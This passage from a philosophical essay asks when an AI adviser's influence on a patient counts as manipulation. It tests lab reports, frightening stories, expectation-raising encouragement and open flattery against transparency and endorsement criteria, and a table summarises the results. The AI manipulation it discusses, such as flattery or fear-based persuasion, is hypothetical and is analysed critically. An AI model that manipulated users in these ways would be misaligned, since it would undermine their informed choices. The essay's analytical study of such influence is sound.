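The lab report should pass, because understanding why the adviser showed it normally gives the patient no reason to doubt what it implies. Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories partly tested this. Participants' belief in the theories still fell when they knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, but the test was partial because they knew the AI's aim and not its methods.

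Encouragement is harder to classify. After the operation, an adviser might tell the patient that she will soon be walking, mainly because people who expect to recover quickly try harder. If she knew the adviser said this to everyone for that reason, she might not try as hard. The encouragement would then fail the test, though few people would call it manipulation. Or it might still work if she knew, as some placebos do. In a 2010 trial led by Ted Kaptchuk, people with irritable bowel syndrome who knew their pills were placebos still reported more relief than people who received no pills. Whether encouragement passes the test could therefore vary between patients.

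Open flattery poses the opposite problem. The patient who enjoys being called brave knows the adviser is using flattery and is still swayed by it.

| Influence | Does it still work when the person knows how it works? | Would many people object? |
|---|---|---|
| Lab report | Yes | No |
| Frightening story | Only if her fear survives the explanation | Yes |
| Encouragement that works by raising expectations | Sometimes | Probably not |
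| Open flattery | Yes | Yes |
| The prosecutor's choice of investigation | Yes | People may disagree |

Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence can accept these results and still deny that open flattery is manipulative. They would also have to deny that the cook manipulates his wife when he openly threatens to hurt himself unless she eats lunch. Ashton and Franklin instead hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and how it works.

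A better test may be whether the person would still accept the influence once she understood it. She might know that her adviser is flattering her and want it to stop, even though it works. Or she might be grateful for the encouragement and prefer not to be told each time how it works. This test fits most people's judgments better than the causal test does, but it relies on her endorsement, which an adviser could also influence.

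Both versions also require someone to know how the message works. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that even a system's designers often don't fully understand its behaviour, and that technical explanations are hard to translate for the public. It suggests measuring people's general understanding of a system instead, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do.

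Even an accurate explanation can be worded in different ways. An adviser could truthfully say that it chose the lab report because it was the strongest evidence available, or because it was the message most likely to change the patient's mind. A distrustful patient might accept the report after the first explanation and reject it after the second, so the result of the test depends partly on who writes the explanation.
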